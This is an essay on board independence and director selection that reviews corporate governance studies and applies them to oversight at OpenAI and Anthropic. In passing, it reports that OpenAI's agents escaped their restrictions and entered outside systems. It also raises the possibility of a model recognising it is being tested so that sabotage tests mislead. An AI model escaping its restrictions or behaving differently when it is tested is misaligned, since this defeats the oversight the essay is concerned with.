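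Companies can also pick a director for his or her opinions. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) followed stock analysts at brokerage firms who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. These analysts had made "buy" or "strong buy" recommendations 82.0% of the time, against 56.9% for all other analysts. The analysts who became directors were also worse at their job than their peers. After appointing them, the companies performed poorly and did more earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better. Such an analyst may have no friendship with the chief executive and no business with the company, so the board could call him or her independent in good faith. An AI company could do the same with a professor whose published work plays down the risks of its products.

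Chief executives do not always propose board candidates. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, used a 2003 federal rule requiring companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Where companies complied, search firms had recommended 44% of the new directors, sitting independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. But the information was missing for 74% of appointments, and a company would have had some reason to omit it if its chief executive had recommended an old friend.

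The chief executive's role in assigning committee seats also matters. In another part of the thesis, on Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2006, Kim counted insiders together with directors who had business, family or past employment ties. These people made up 21% of the audit committee where the chief executive took part in assigning directors to committees, compared with 8% where the chief executive did not. Stock exchange rules have since prevented most of this, but some of the influence seems to have shifted to social ties. Kim found that after the reforms of 2002 and 2003, some companies removed audit committee members with conventional ties and appointed people with social ties instead. These companies later managed their earnings more than others did.

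Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found a similar substitution within management. When regulation forced boards to become more independent, chief executives ended up with more allies among the company's top managers, through new appointments and existing friendships. This did not happen where the chief executive had gained friends on the board. A board can therefore become more independent while hearing from fewer managers willing to contradict the chief executive.

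### Takeovers

Acquisitions are a good test of oversight because the chief executive usually proposes them, the board has to approve them, and the share price shows investors' reaction within days. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, assembled data on 2,083 American companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. They counted a tie if a director and the chief executive sat on another board together, had once worked for the same employer, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. These ties are somewhat better evidence that two people know each other than a shared region of birth.

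Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with ties to them, and companies with more ties made more acquisitions. Fracassi and Tate examined 601 sizable bids and measured how the buyer's shares moved over three days. When an above-average proportion of the buyer's independent directors had ties to the chief executive, its shares fell by 0.81%. In the other bids, they rose by 0.15%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The average bid by a company with many ties cost its shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average bid by the others. The gap between the two percentages is only weakly significant, and the dollar figures depend heavily on a few very large companies.

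The damage was mostly in companies whose charters and state laws gave shareholders few ways to resist management. Where shareholders had strong rights, bids did about equally well whether or not the directors had ties. Outside pressure seems to make up for a friendly board. A company whose founder holds most of the votes lacks that pressure, so it has more to lose from weak directors.

By contrast, Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, also studied social ties at American companies, from 2000 to 2010, and found that companies with more ties made fewer acquisitions. The two samples cover mostly the same years, so the difference probably comes from how each study defined a tie and which other factors it accounted for. This is a reason not to rely on any one of these estimates.

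Breno Schmidt, in *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015), offered a way to reconcile some of the findings. He separated the companies that had most to gain from a board's advice from those that most needed monitoring. Social ties were associated with better market reactions to bids in the first group and worse ones in the second, much as Adams and Ferreira's model implies. Kang, Liu and colleagues, in *Friendly Boards and Innovation* (2018), found that companies with friendlier boards produced more patents and that later inventors cited those patents more often. Research often fails, and a chief executive may be more willing to discuss a risky project with directors who won't treat failure as grounds for dismissal. AI companies depend on that sort of research, but the same openness toward risky projects is less welcome if the risk falls on other people.

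### Boards are chosen, not assigned

Companies do not choose directors at random, and their choices often depend on how the company is doing. This makes it hard to measure the effect of independent directors by comparing companies. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, trouble leads a board to add independent directors. A researcher who then compares companies will find more independent directors at those with poor results, and may wrongly conclude that the directors caused them.

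This may be why decades of studies found little connection between board makeup and company performance. Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) surveyed the research in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and reported that a board's makeup was not related to company performance, but was related to particular decisions, such as replacing the chief executive, buying other companies and setting executive pay. Another possible reason is that the studies counted directors with ties to the chief executive as independent. Fracassi and Tate also found no significant link between independence and company value until they reclassified those directors as insiders.

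One way around the problem is to study directors' sudden deaths, which boards don't plan. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) examined stock prices after such deaths between 1994 and 2007. The sample included 229 deaths, 108 of them among independent directors, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011). When an independent director died, the company's shares fell by 0.85% on average, or about $35 million for a typical company in the sample, so investors evidently valued these directors. An earlier version (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2009) reported a smaller fall if the director had joined under the current chief executive or had served on the board for a long time. This fits well with the work on co-option, which used a quite different method.

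Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, judged how powerful directors were by their positions in the wider network of business contacts. Share prices fell significantly only after the sudden deaths of powerful independent directors. They suggest that such directors have better access to information, more credibility when they challenge a chief executive, or both. An independent director with few business contacts may therefore make little difference, at least to investors.

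Fracassi and Tate also used deaths, along with retirements. After an independent director with ties to the chief executive died or retired, the company's market value rose by about 7% relative to its book value, compared with companies that lost a director without ties. This is a large effect for one person. However, only 17 of the directors with ties had died, and the difference was not significant for deaths alone. The main result therefore depends largely on retirements, which directors can time. A loyal director might stay to help a friend through a difficult period and retire when things improve, which would make the departure look like the cause of the recovery. Fracassi and Tate thought this unlikely because they saw no sign that companies brought in well-connected directors during hard times.

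Deaths are also an imperfect experiment. Research from Rice University, reported by the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, covered 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012. Companies that lost a director made almost 4% fewer acquisitions afterward than other companies. The researchers thought the death might have reminded the chief executive of his or her own mortality. If they are right, part of any fall in takeovers after the death of a chief executive's friend may come from grief rather than stricter monitoring by the remaining directors.

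The stock exchanges' 2002 requirement of an independent majority provides another kind of test, because it forced some companies to change their boards. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), found that adding outsiders improved performance where they could easily learn about the business and worsened it where they could not. The two results largely cancel out when averaged over all companies, which may be one more reason the older studies found no effect.

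Bowen and Taillard (2025), in *Revisiting board independence mandates*, studied the same rules by comparing two groups of companies. The first group had directors who could soon count as independent without leaving the board, for example because they had stopped working for the company three years earlier. The second group had to replace directors, and its return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to the first. Bowen and Taillard attributed the gap to higher overhead costs and lower labor productivity, and concluded that former employees in particular had known things about the business that their replacements did not.

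Coles and colleagues had also used the 2002 rules but reached a different conclusion. Independent directors whom a company adds to satisfy a new rule arrive after the chief executive, so the reform increased co-option along with independence. Coles and colleagues thought the new directors were too beholden to the chief executive, while Bowen and Taillard thought they knew too little about the company. Both could easily be true of the same director, and the reform changed directors' ties to the chief executive and their knowledge of the company at the same time. The rules also arrived just after the Enron scandal, together with new audit requirements and much closer press attention, so it is difficult to say how much of what followed was due to the directors.

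There is fairly good evidence that directors are more lenient with a chief executive they have ties to. Several methods give similar results, and the effects on pay are large enough to matter. The evidence that cutting those ties improves company performance is much weaker, and cutting them may well hurt performance at companies that outsiders struggle to understand.

### From share prices to AI safety

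An AI developer is hard for outsiders to understand. The dangers of an unreleased model are known mainly to the people building it, and even they may be unsure. Judging by the findings of Duchin and colleagues, outside directors do worst at companies like this. One response is to appoint more directors who already know the company, but they bring their loyalties with them. Another is to make the information easier to get, by giving directors their own technical staff and direct access to the people who run the safety tests.

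Directors also need time, because even those with no ties to the chief executive can miss problems in long board papers. ECGI (2026), a corporate governance research institute, reported after a roundtable in Singapore that limited capacity held boards back more than the quality of their directors did. It favored giving every director a basic grasp of AI, with support from paid outside experts, over appointing a single specialist. It also warned that using AI to monitor risks more heavily can add to a board's workload.

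The main studies measured pay, dismissals, takeovers, profits and share prices, not harm to the public, and a safety-minded director could look bad on several of these measures. Suppose a director persuades the board to hold back a profitable model for six months because it could help people make weapons. The company's revenue falls, and if the director then dies, its shares may rise. Under the methods described above, that director would appear to have reduced the company's value. For the same reason, Bowen and Taillard's finding that former employees help a company run efficiently does not show whether they would help it to be careful.

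Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Companies with friendly boards could do slightly better in almost every year and still be more likely to suffer a failure that outweighs those gains. A sample of 1,500 ordinary companies over fifteen years would probably not reveal that risk.

The research on dismissal is also limited to whether boards act against a chief executive whose results are bad. Directors worried about AI safety may need to restrain one whose results are excellent, when customers, investors and employees are all pleased. No study here tested that directly. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, though, successful chief executives have the most say over who joins the board, so the next few directors at a company that has just released the industry's best AI model are likely to be the least demanding.

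## What do executives from other companies bring to a board?

Boards often choose an executive from another company when they want a director who understands management but has no history with their own managers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. Of the fifteen outside directors on their boards in late 2026, eight have been chief executives, and most of those still are. Two of the fifteen have done research on AI safety. Studies of American companies suggest that a sitting chief executive adds prestige to a board but has little effect on the company's performance. Knowledge of the company's industry seems to be more valuable.

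### Why boards want them

Executives from other companies can help a board notice easily missed weaknesses in the chief executive's proposals. Suppose an AI company wants to commit $60 billion to data centers over five years because it expects its revenue to triple. A director who has built a budget around a forecast and then missed it will want to know which contracts the company can cancel and how much of the growth depends on a few large customers. A professor or a retired general could ask the same questions but is less likely to think of them.

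Executive experience also helps directors read board papers. Executives choose which results go on the first page or in an appendix, and what to compare the results with. Someone who has prepared such papers knows how much these choices can affect the board's impression. If a summary of safety tests lists no critical findings, a former executive may ask who defined "critical" and whether staff dropped any tests to meet the launch date.

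Operating executives can also help to recruit senior managers, including the next chief executive. A board can hardly threaten to dismiss the chief executive if it has no credible successor in mind, and the threat is more believable if one of the directors could run the company for six months. If chief executives share information to get good advice, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, a director who advises well may also learn things that a stern outsider would not.

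### Why critics doubt them

Sitting chief executives already have full-time jobs, and a crisis can affect both companies at once. A market crash or a wave of cyberattacks would keep these directors busy at their own firms just when the other board needed to meet every day.

Executives from other companies also have reasons to sympathize with the chief executive they supervise. They answer to boards of their own and want those boards to be patient. They have a more direct interest in pay, because boards usually set a chief executive's pay by looking at similar companies, so a raise at one company raises the benchmark for the others. Retired executives no longer gain from this, but they may still sympathize with the chief executive.

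Many of these people know one another. Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY and joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, belongs to two associations of chief executives, the Business Roundtable and the Business Council, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Such memberships show how easily two executives can have friends in common without any tie that a stock exchange would count, though they are not evidence of favoritism.

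The objection specific to AI is that business experience mostly teaches people about risks that show up quickly. An executive who launches a weak product sees sales fall within months and can fix or withdraw it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may cause no trouble in ordinary use, and the company can't take it back once somebody has stolen a copy. Even thirty successful launches may teach an executive nothing about this danger, and they could make him or her too confident.

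### What changes when a chief executive joins

*Why do firms appoint CEOs as outside directors?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) is the main study of sitting chief executives as outside directors. Its sample covered more than 26,000 board appointments at listed American companies, of which 1,731, about one in fifteen, went to chief executives. These figures come from MBA Depot's summary of an earlier version of the paper.

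Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2008) reported in the working paper that chief executives tended to join the boards of large, established companies that were near their own and had similar financial policies and governance. They were also more likely to join companies where insiders owned little stock and the board already included other chief executives. A company's share price reacted better when it appointed its first outside chief executive to the board than when it appointed an outside director who was not a chief executive. Fahlenbrach and colleagues call this a certification benefit, because investors are reassured when a busy person with a reputation to lose has looked at the company and agreed to join.

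Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that appointing an outside chief executive to the board had no later effect on the company's operating performance, its decisions or its own chief executive's pay. Operating performance did fall, however, after companies appointed interlocked directors, who are typically chief executives whose own boards include the head of the company they are joining. strategy+business' *Do CEOs Make Good Board Members?* concluded that companies shouldn't expect chief executives on the board to improve results.

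The study found neither better performance nor softer treatment on pay, which counts against both the enthusiasts and the critics. But this result is an average, in which good advice could offset weak monitoring. Chief executives also chose established companies, where a new director may have had little to fix. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a sitting chief executive would do on the board of a young AI company with a powerful founder.

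Older research on pay gave the critics more support. In *CEO Compensation as Tournament and Social Comparison* (1988), O'Reilly, Main and Crystal studied 105 large American companies and found that chief executives earned more where the outside directors who set their pay earned more in their own jobs. Directors may well treat their own salaries as normal, though it's also possible that companies that pay generously attract well-paid directors. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no rise in pay after an appointment, which makes sympathy a less convincing explanation.

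There is better evidence that connections help people get board seats. Kim, Fahlenbrach and Low found in *CEO networks and the labor market for directors* that directors who serve under a well-connected chief executive are more likely to win seats at other companies within that executive's network. They also found that directors did not become beholden to the chief executives who recommended them. This seems at odds with the work of Coles and colleagues on co-opted directors, but a co-opted director may owe his or her only seat to the chief executive, whereas a director recommended for a second seat already has one.

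### Busy directors and retired ones

In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), Fich and Shivdasani called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more board seats. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their book values. They were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

In *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013), Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan reached a more favorable conclusion about younger companies. Among companies that had recently gone public, busy boards were associated with higher company value, probably because these companies needed advice and contacts more than supervision. The benefit was smallest at the largest and most established companies. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, is as new to the stock market as the companies that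 gained from busy directors, but it is also larger than nearly all the companies that saw no gain.

Both studies counted board seats, which is a poor measure of how much time a sitting executive has. A retiree with three seats would count as busy, but someone who runs a bank with tens of thousands of employees and holds one outside seat would not.

Researchers seldom compare sitting executives directly with retired ones. *Are Current CEOs the Best Board Members?* (Larcker and Tayan, 2011) discusses a survey in which most directors thought sitting chief executives were no better on a board than anyone else, and many complained that these executives were too busy. The survey records only opinions, but the directors had watched such executives at work. Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied sitting chief executives, so their results don't carry over to someone like Reed Hastings, who no longer runs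 Netflix. Retired executives have more time and no company of their own to protect, but their experience becomes outdated, and quickly in AI. Someone who last ran a company in 2020, for example, never had to decide how much of its software AI agents should write.

### Knowing the industry

Directors' knowledge of the company's own industry has a better record. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (2015), Wang, Xie and Zhu found that companies did less earnings management when their audit committees included independent directors with experience in the company's industry. Companies with more of these directors on the compensation committee gave their chief executives less pay above the expected level. When more of them sat on the full board, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs over poor results.

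*Board Expertise* (2014), by Dass, Kini and colleagues, linked having directors from a company's supplier or customer industries to higher company value, especially where information about those industries was hard to get. Companies choose their directors, so neither study proves that the expertise caused the improvement. Both fit the finding of Duchin and colleagues that outside directors do well when they can learn about the business easily.

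The people with the most relevant knowledge for an AI developer's board usually work for its rivals. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Companies therefore turn to academics, people who have left the industry, and executives at customers and suppliers, which may have their own interest in what the board decides.

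Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a former research leader at an AI company has industry expertise, but the head of a bank does not. If their findings hold for AI, the researcher should be the better monitor, even of pay and accounts.

### The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists seven independent directors, and OpenAI has since added three more. Vince and David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, joined in July 2026. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), followed in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit only and a non-voting observer at the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has the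 same arrangement.

Anthropic has five outside directors, according to a chart that The Information updated in May 2026. A Reuters report in October, which KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*, also listed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as directors. The chart is the latest source for Jay Kreps's and Yasmin Razavi's membership on the board. Many details about OpenAI's directors come from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

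| Director | Main operating or professional post | Current? | Technical or safety background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Co-chief executive of Salesforce; now runs Sierra, an AI startup | Sierra only | Software |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Former technology chief of Facebook |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Chief executive of the Gates Foundation | No | Oncologist; developed cancer drugs |
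| Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | No | Cybersecurity |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Yes | Finance, not technical |
| Nicole Seligman | General counsel of Sony | No | Law, not technical |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Engineer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | Former risk chief at Goldman Sachs |
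| Zico Kolter (nonprofit only) | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | AI safety research |
| Paul Christiano (nonprofit only) | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Now a government adviser | AI safety research |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Reed Hastings | Chief executive of Netflix | No | Computer science |
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | Yes, in May 2026 | Software |
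| Chris Liddell | Finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | No | Finance, not technical |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | Yes | Physician; developed drugs |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Yes | Technology investing |

Five of OpenAI's ten outside directors have been chief executives of companies, as have three of Anthropic's five. These counts exclude Desmond-Hellmann, who ran a very large charity, and Liddell, who held top jobs at several companies but did not lead them.

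Kolter and Christiano are the only two who have made a career of AI safety research, and neither has a vote on the board of OpenAI's operating company. No outside director who votes on either company's board comes from that field. This counts only career researchers, though. Nakasone knows a great deal about protecting computer systems from foreign spies, which matters if someone tries to steal a model. He and D'Angelo also sit on the Safety and Security Committee and have presumably learned from its reviews.

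Until May 2024, Anthropic's board had a director closer to the field, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Kreps joined at about the time Muehlhauser stepped down. The board still has some knowledge of AI safety because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher who has written about it, but the outside directors have to check his decisions.

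### Operating experience or AI safety expertise?

Both companies have mostly justified their choices by pointing to the directors' experience with large organizations. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, then the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, and OpenAI cited their work in "navigating complex regulatory environments". It chose Ogunlesi for his knowledge of corporate finance and infrastructure, which is useful to a company that needs enormous data centers. Taylor, the chair, said Vélez and Vince would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

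Anthropic gave similar reasons. It valued Kreps's experience of building and scaling technology companies, and Daniela Amodei, its president, praised Liddell's record in technology, public service and governance. Anthropic said Narasimhan had spent years getting powerful new technology to people "safely and at scale".

Some of these appointments also suit a company that plans to sell shares to the public, because a listed company needs directors who understand auditors and investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted that Liddell had played a key part in taking General Motors public. Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026) described the choice of Vélez and Vince as the clearest sign yet that OpenAI was preparing to list.

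OpenAI explained Christiano's appointment differently, saying its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He immediately did so, writing that he saw a significant risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Dmytro Sizov (2026) adds that OpenAI was then under scrutiny because its agents had escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems.

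Anthropic looks for this expertise in the trustees who choose its directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, and wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In any case, the directors, not the trustees, see the plans for a particular model.

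The best argument for a board of experienced generalists is that it can hire specialists, the approach ECGI's roundtable preferred. A lone specialist on the board can do harm if the other directors stop thinking about safety and just ask that person whether a model is safe. AI safety researchers also disagree about how large the risks are and which tests are meaningful, so a single specialist brings only one view.

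But an adviser mostly answers the questions that directors think to ask, and has no vote when management dislikes the answer. Suppose a company reports that its new model attempted no sabotage in 5,000 tests. An executive might ask whether the team had enough time, while a safety researcher would ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested. If it could, the 5,000 clean results prove very little. A board probably needs an executive and at least two safety researchers, so that the researchers can disagree with each other in front of the other directors.

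Appointing researchers doesn't remove the problem of close circles either, because the field is small and many of its leading people have worked for the companies they would oversee. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

Drug development is perhaps the closest any of the executives have come to the problem. Narasimhan and Desmond-Hellmann both worked in an industry that tests its products in stages and abandons many of them, sometimes after spending heavily. Directors with that background may accept a long delay more easily than a software executive would. But drug companies have an agreed method, the controlled trial, while Christiano said on joining OpenAI's board that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". A government regulator also decides whether a drug goes on sale, whereas an AI company mostly decides for itself whether to release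 a product.

Anthropic has given this work to a safety and risk committee whose members, as of October 2026, were Narasimhan and Liddell. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The two directors may therefore have to judge whether that process is still under control, and their experience with drug trials and stock offerings has not prepared them to do so. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators standing access to its models, and the committee would benefit most if those evaluators reported to it directly.

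## What happens when people move between a company's management and its board?

One reason to put a former executive on an AI company's board is that people who have worked there usually know its weak points best. Directors also move into management. Fidji Simo left OpenAI's board for a senior job under Sam Altman in 2025, and Dina Powell McCormick went from Meta's board into its management a few months later. Stock exchange rules make former employees wait three years before they can count as independent directors, but no comparable rule applies to directors who become employees.

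### When the old chief executive stays

Large companies often keep a departing chief executive on the board for a while. NACD Directorship (2025), a magazine for company directors, looked at 93 large American companies that had disclosed a change of chief executive in the previous year. Nearly half of the departing chief executives became executive chair, a paid job that usually lasts six to 18 months. Lower-ranking executives also move to the board. Toby Shannan stepped down as chief operating officer of Shopify, the e-commerce company, in September 2022 and joined its board the following January, according to Shopify's *Form 10-K/A* (2026).

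A former head of an AI company who joined its board might know that engineers built one of its safety tests in a week to meet a launch date, and that nobody has improved it since. But they may also have approved that test, and would have to admit that in front of colleagues.

Chief Executive's *When Is it Wise to Retain Former CEOs on the Board?*, by the accounting professor Jason Schloetzer, describes how Michael Ruettgers stepped down as chief executive of EMC, a data storage company, in 2001 but stayed as chair. He kept going to weekly operations meetings and expected his successor, Joseph Tucci, to consult him on key decisions. Tucci wanted to streamline the 28 days of quality checks on new products. Ruettgers backed the checks and made him prove that a leaner process would work, which took six months. The new process halved the cost of testing.

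That probably wasted six months for a maker of storage equipment. But if the company had been selling an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, the public might have welcomed a chair who made the new chief executive prove that less testing was enough.

*CEO Turnover and Retention Light* (Evans, Nagarajan and Schloetzer, 2010) examined 358 changes of chief executive at listed American companies between 1998 and 2001. In 130 of them, the former chief executive stayed on the board for at least two years. These companies tended to choose a successor with less bargaining power, often a younger insider who had never run a company. When a non-founder stayed, the company's shares did worse over the next two years. Founders who stayed made no significant difference, perhaps because they were more attached to the company.

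The choice of successor may explain part of this result. A board influenced by the old chief executive might keep him as a director and choose a successor who is unlikely to challenge him. Making him leave the board later would then not help much.

*When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2012) examines what new chief executives did after 181 successions at listed makers of computer hardware, software and electronics from 1994 to 2006. The former chief executive chaired the board at the time of succession in 51% of cases and remained chair for at least three years in 26%.

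While the predecessor was chair, the new chief executive changed the company's spending pattern less, sold fewer businesses and parted with fewer senior managers. The new chief executive still bought companies and hired managers at about the usual rate, so the predecessor's presence seems mainly to have protected what was already there. A burst of sales and departures followed once the predecessor left the chair. These effects did not depend on whether the predecessor had founded the company or owned a lot of its stock. Walton College's *Above Board*, drawing on later research by Cummings, Eggers and Wang, suggests that independent directors may be able to reduce the predecessor's influence.

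The company's results also changed less under a predecessor. Quigley and Hambrick's estimates imply that return on assets, relative to the industry, moved about 29% less from its earlier level. Improvements were about a third smaller and declines about an eighth smaller, though the effect on declines could well be due to chance. Quigley and Hambrick suggested that predecessors prevent big successes more than big failures, but warned that they had not set out to test this. Their caution was justified because both estimates are imprecise and the difference between them could also be due to chance.

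*Former CEO Directors* (Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan, 2011) is much more favorable. Companies with a former chief executive on the board had better accounting results on average, and the successor's job depended more closely on performance. Such a company can also rehire the former chief executive, as Starbucks did with Howard Schultz in 2008. An earlier version of the paper reported more investment and faster asset growth at these companies, even after adjusting for the kind of company that keeps its former chief executive.

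The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Evans and colleagues used share returns, which depend on what investors already expected, so a company can have healthy profits and still have poor returns. Quigley and Hambrick counted only predecessors who chaired the board, in industries where failing to change is dangerous. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan found that companies were more likely to keep reappointing the most successful former chief executives, and no statistical adjustment fully removes the effect of that selection.

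Taken together, the findings suggest that former chief executives judge their successors strictly and their own records leniently. At an AI company, the strictness would help if the danger came from something new, such as a successor's plan to give AI agents wide access to customers' computer systems. The leniency would do harm if the danger came from an old decision, such as keeping the company's models on a network that too many employees could reach.

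None of this research fits the leading AI companies well. Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg all co-founded the companies they run, and none of them has a predecessor on the board. A former executive who joins one of these boards will probably have worked for the chief executive they now oversee, as Sheryl Sandberg had at Meta. The main worry is then loyalty to a former boss, or sometimes a grudge. Time away may weaken both. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI five years before he became a director of its nonprofit.

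### Fidji Simo and Dina Powell McCormick

Simo was running the delivery company Instacart when she joined OpenAI's board on March 8, 2024, the same day that Altman rejoined it. On May 7, 2025, Altman told employees in a message that OpenAI (2025) published that Simo would become chief executive of applications and report to him. She would lead the business and operations teams that bring OpenAI's research to the public, while research, computing and safety would still report directly to Altman. Field (2025) reported in *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk of OpenAI* that she was due to start on August 18 and would run at least a third of the company.

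OpenAI's announcement said she had served as a director "over the past year" but gave no date for her departure from the board. Shopify, where she is still a director, calls her a former director of OpenAI on its *Board of Directors* page but gives no date either. OpenAI completed a restructuring on October 28, 2025, which Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. The list of directors that OpenAI published afterward does not include her, so she left between May 2025 and the publication of that list.

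The exact date she left the board matters because, if she stayed until she started work in August, OpenAI spent more than three months with a director who had already agreed to work for the person she was overseeing. Even if she resigned on the day of the announcement, she must have discussed the job while she was a director. Altman wrote that he had hoped to announce it a few weeks later but a leak sped up the announcement, so the talks were well advanced by early May.

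Two days before OpenAI announced Simo's job, it made a decision on one of its largest questions, saying that its nonprofit would keep control of the company, NBC San Diego reported. Nothing suggests that the job affected her view of this decision, which was if anything less convenient for management than the earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control. But the job announcement did not say whether she had recused herself from any board decisions while she was discussing the job.

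Simo went on medical leave in April 2026. On July 9 she said she would give up her full-time job and become a part-time adviser because recovering from a chronic illness would take longer than she had expected (Reuters, *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave*, 2026).

Simo had moved from a board into management once before. She joined Instacart's board in January 2021 and became the company's chief executive seven months later, according to Fortune (2025). She replaced the chief executive, Apoorva Mehta, instead of working for him.

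Powell McCormick, a banker who had been a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and left it in December. In January 2026 Meta named her president and vice chairman. She was no longer a director when Meta announced the job, so the two roles were more clearly separated than at OpenAI. Still, a few weeks is a short time to agree on such a senior post, and the dates do not show whether the talks began before she resigned. Zuckerberg's majority of the votes gave him the final say over her board seat and great influence over the job.

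People also move between management and the board at companies outside AI. Lulu Cheng Meservey, now a Shopify director, spent six months on the board of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2022 and then became the company's communications chief.

### What the prospect of a job does to a director

Suppose a director thinks he has a 10% chance of getting a job at the company worth $30 million, and that voting against the chief executive's favorite product launch would cut that chance to 2%. Voting against it would cost him $2.4 million in expected pay, twenty times the exchanges' $120,000 limit on direct pay from the company.

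Several directors may hope for the same executive post, which only one can get, and some may hope for years without receiving an offer. A count of directors who became executives would therefore miss many whose judgment the prospect of a job had affected.

The prospect of a management job could also make a director more useful. A director who wants to impress the chief executive may prepare better and ask sharper questions, and a confident chief executive may prefer to hire people who argue. But a director who hopes to become chief executive has a reason to be too harsh on the current one, because the job usually opens only when that person leaves.

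There is little direct evidence about which of these effects is strongest, because researchers cannot observe what directors hope for and boards seldom publish how each member voted. The closest comparison is the work of Cohen and colleagues on optimistic stock analysts who joined company boards. Some of the analysts may have been optimistic in order to win a seat, or the companies may have preferred analysts who were already optimistic. Researchers studying directors who became executives would have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart.

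### Why the waiting period covers only one direction

Payroll records show whether a director used to work for the company, but an independence test is much harder to write for a future management job, because the director may not have told anyone they want it. By the time they start the job, any damage to their earlier board decisions has already happened.

Boards can catch the clearest cases under the exchanges' general standard. Directors who know that a colleague has signed an employment contract with the company would struggle to find that the colleague has no material relationship with it. They are less likely to know about the months of conversation before the contract was signed.

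Simo did not have to wait before moving from OpenAI's board to a job in its management. But if OpenAI were a listed company and she rejoined its board, she could not count as independent until at least July 2029.

American law restricts similar moves in auditing and government. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. Federal officials negotiating for a job generally must stay out of government matters that affect the prospective employer's finances.

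### Waiting periods, disclosure and recusal

Schloetzer's article describes two ways companies have tried to keep former chief executives from staying on the board. Qwest, a telephone company, required its chief executive to resign as a director on leaving the job. When Jeffrey Bewkes took over Time Warner, his contract reportedly let him quit if his predecessor stayed on the board for more than a year. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that a board that wants the predecessor's advice could hire that person as a consultant for about six months.

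A company could require directors who want a job there to wait a year between leaving the board and starting work. A director has less reason to please the chief executive if the job is a year away and the company might withdraw it in the meantime. The rule would have to cover consulting contracts too, because otherwise the company could pay the person as an adviser until the year was over.

The rule should not cover the chief executive's own job, because a board may need one of its members to take over at a day's notice, and the other directors make that appointment. The risk that directors will be lenient is greatest with jobs the chief executive can hand out, such as president or finance chief.

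AI companies could object that few people understand the technology well enough to run or oversee them, and that a waiting period would exclude some of those people. But boards also tend to hire people they know. Jenter and Cziraki found in *The Market for CEOs* that more than 80% of new chief executives at large American companies were current or former employees or directors of the company that hired them. Their sample covered large companies in general, so the small pool of candidates at AI companies may reflect boards' preference for familiar people as much as any shortage of talent.

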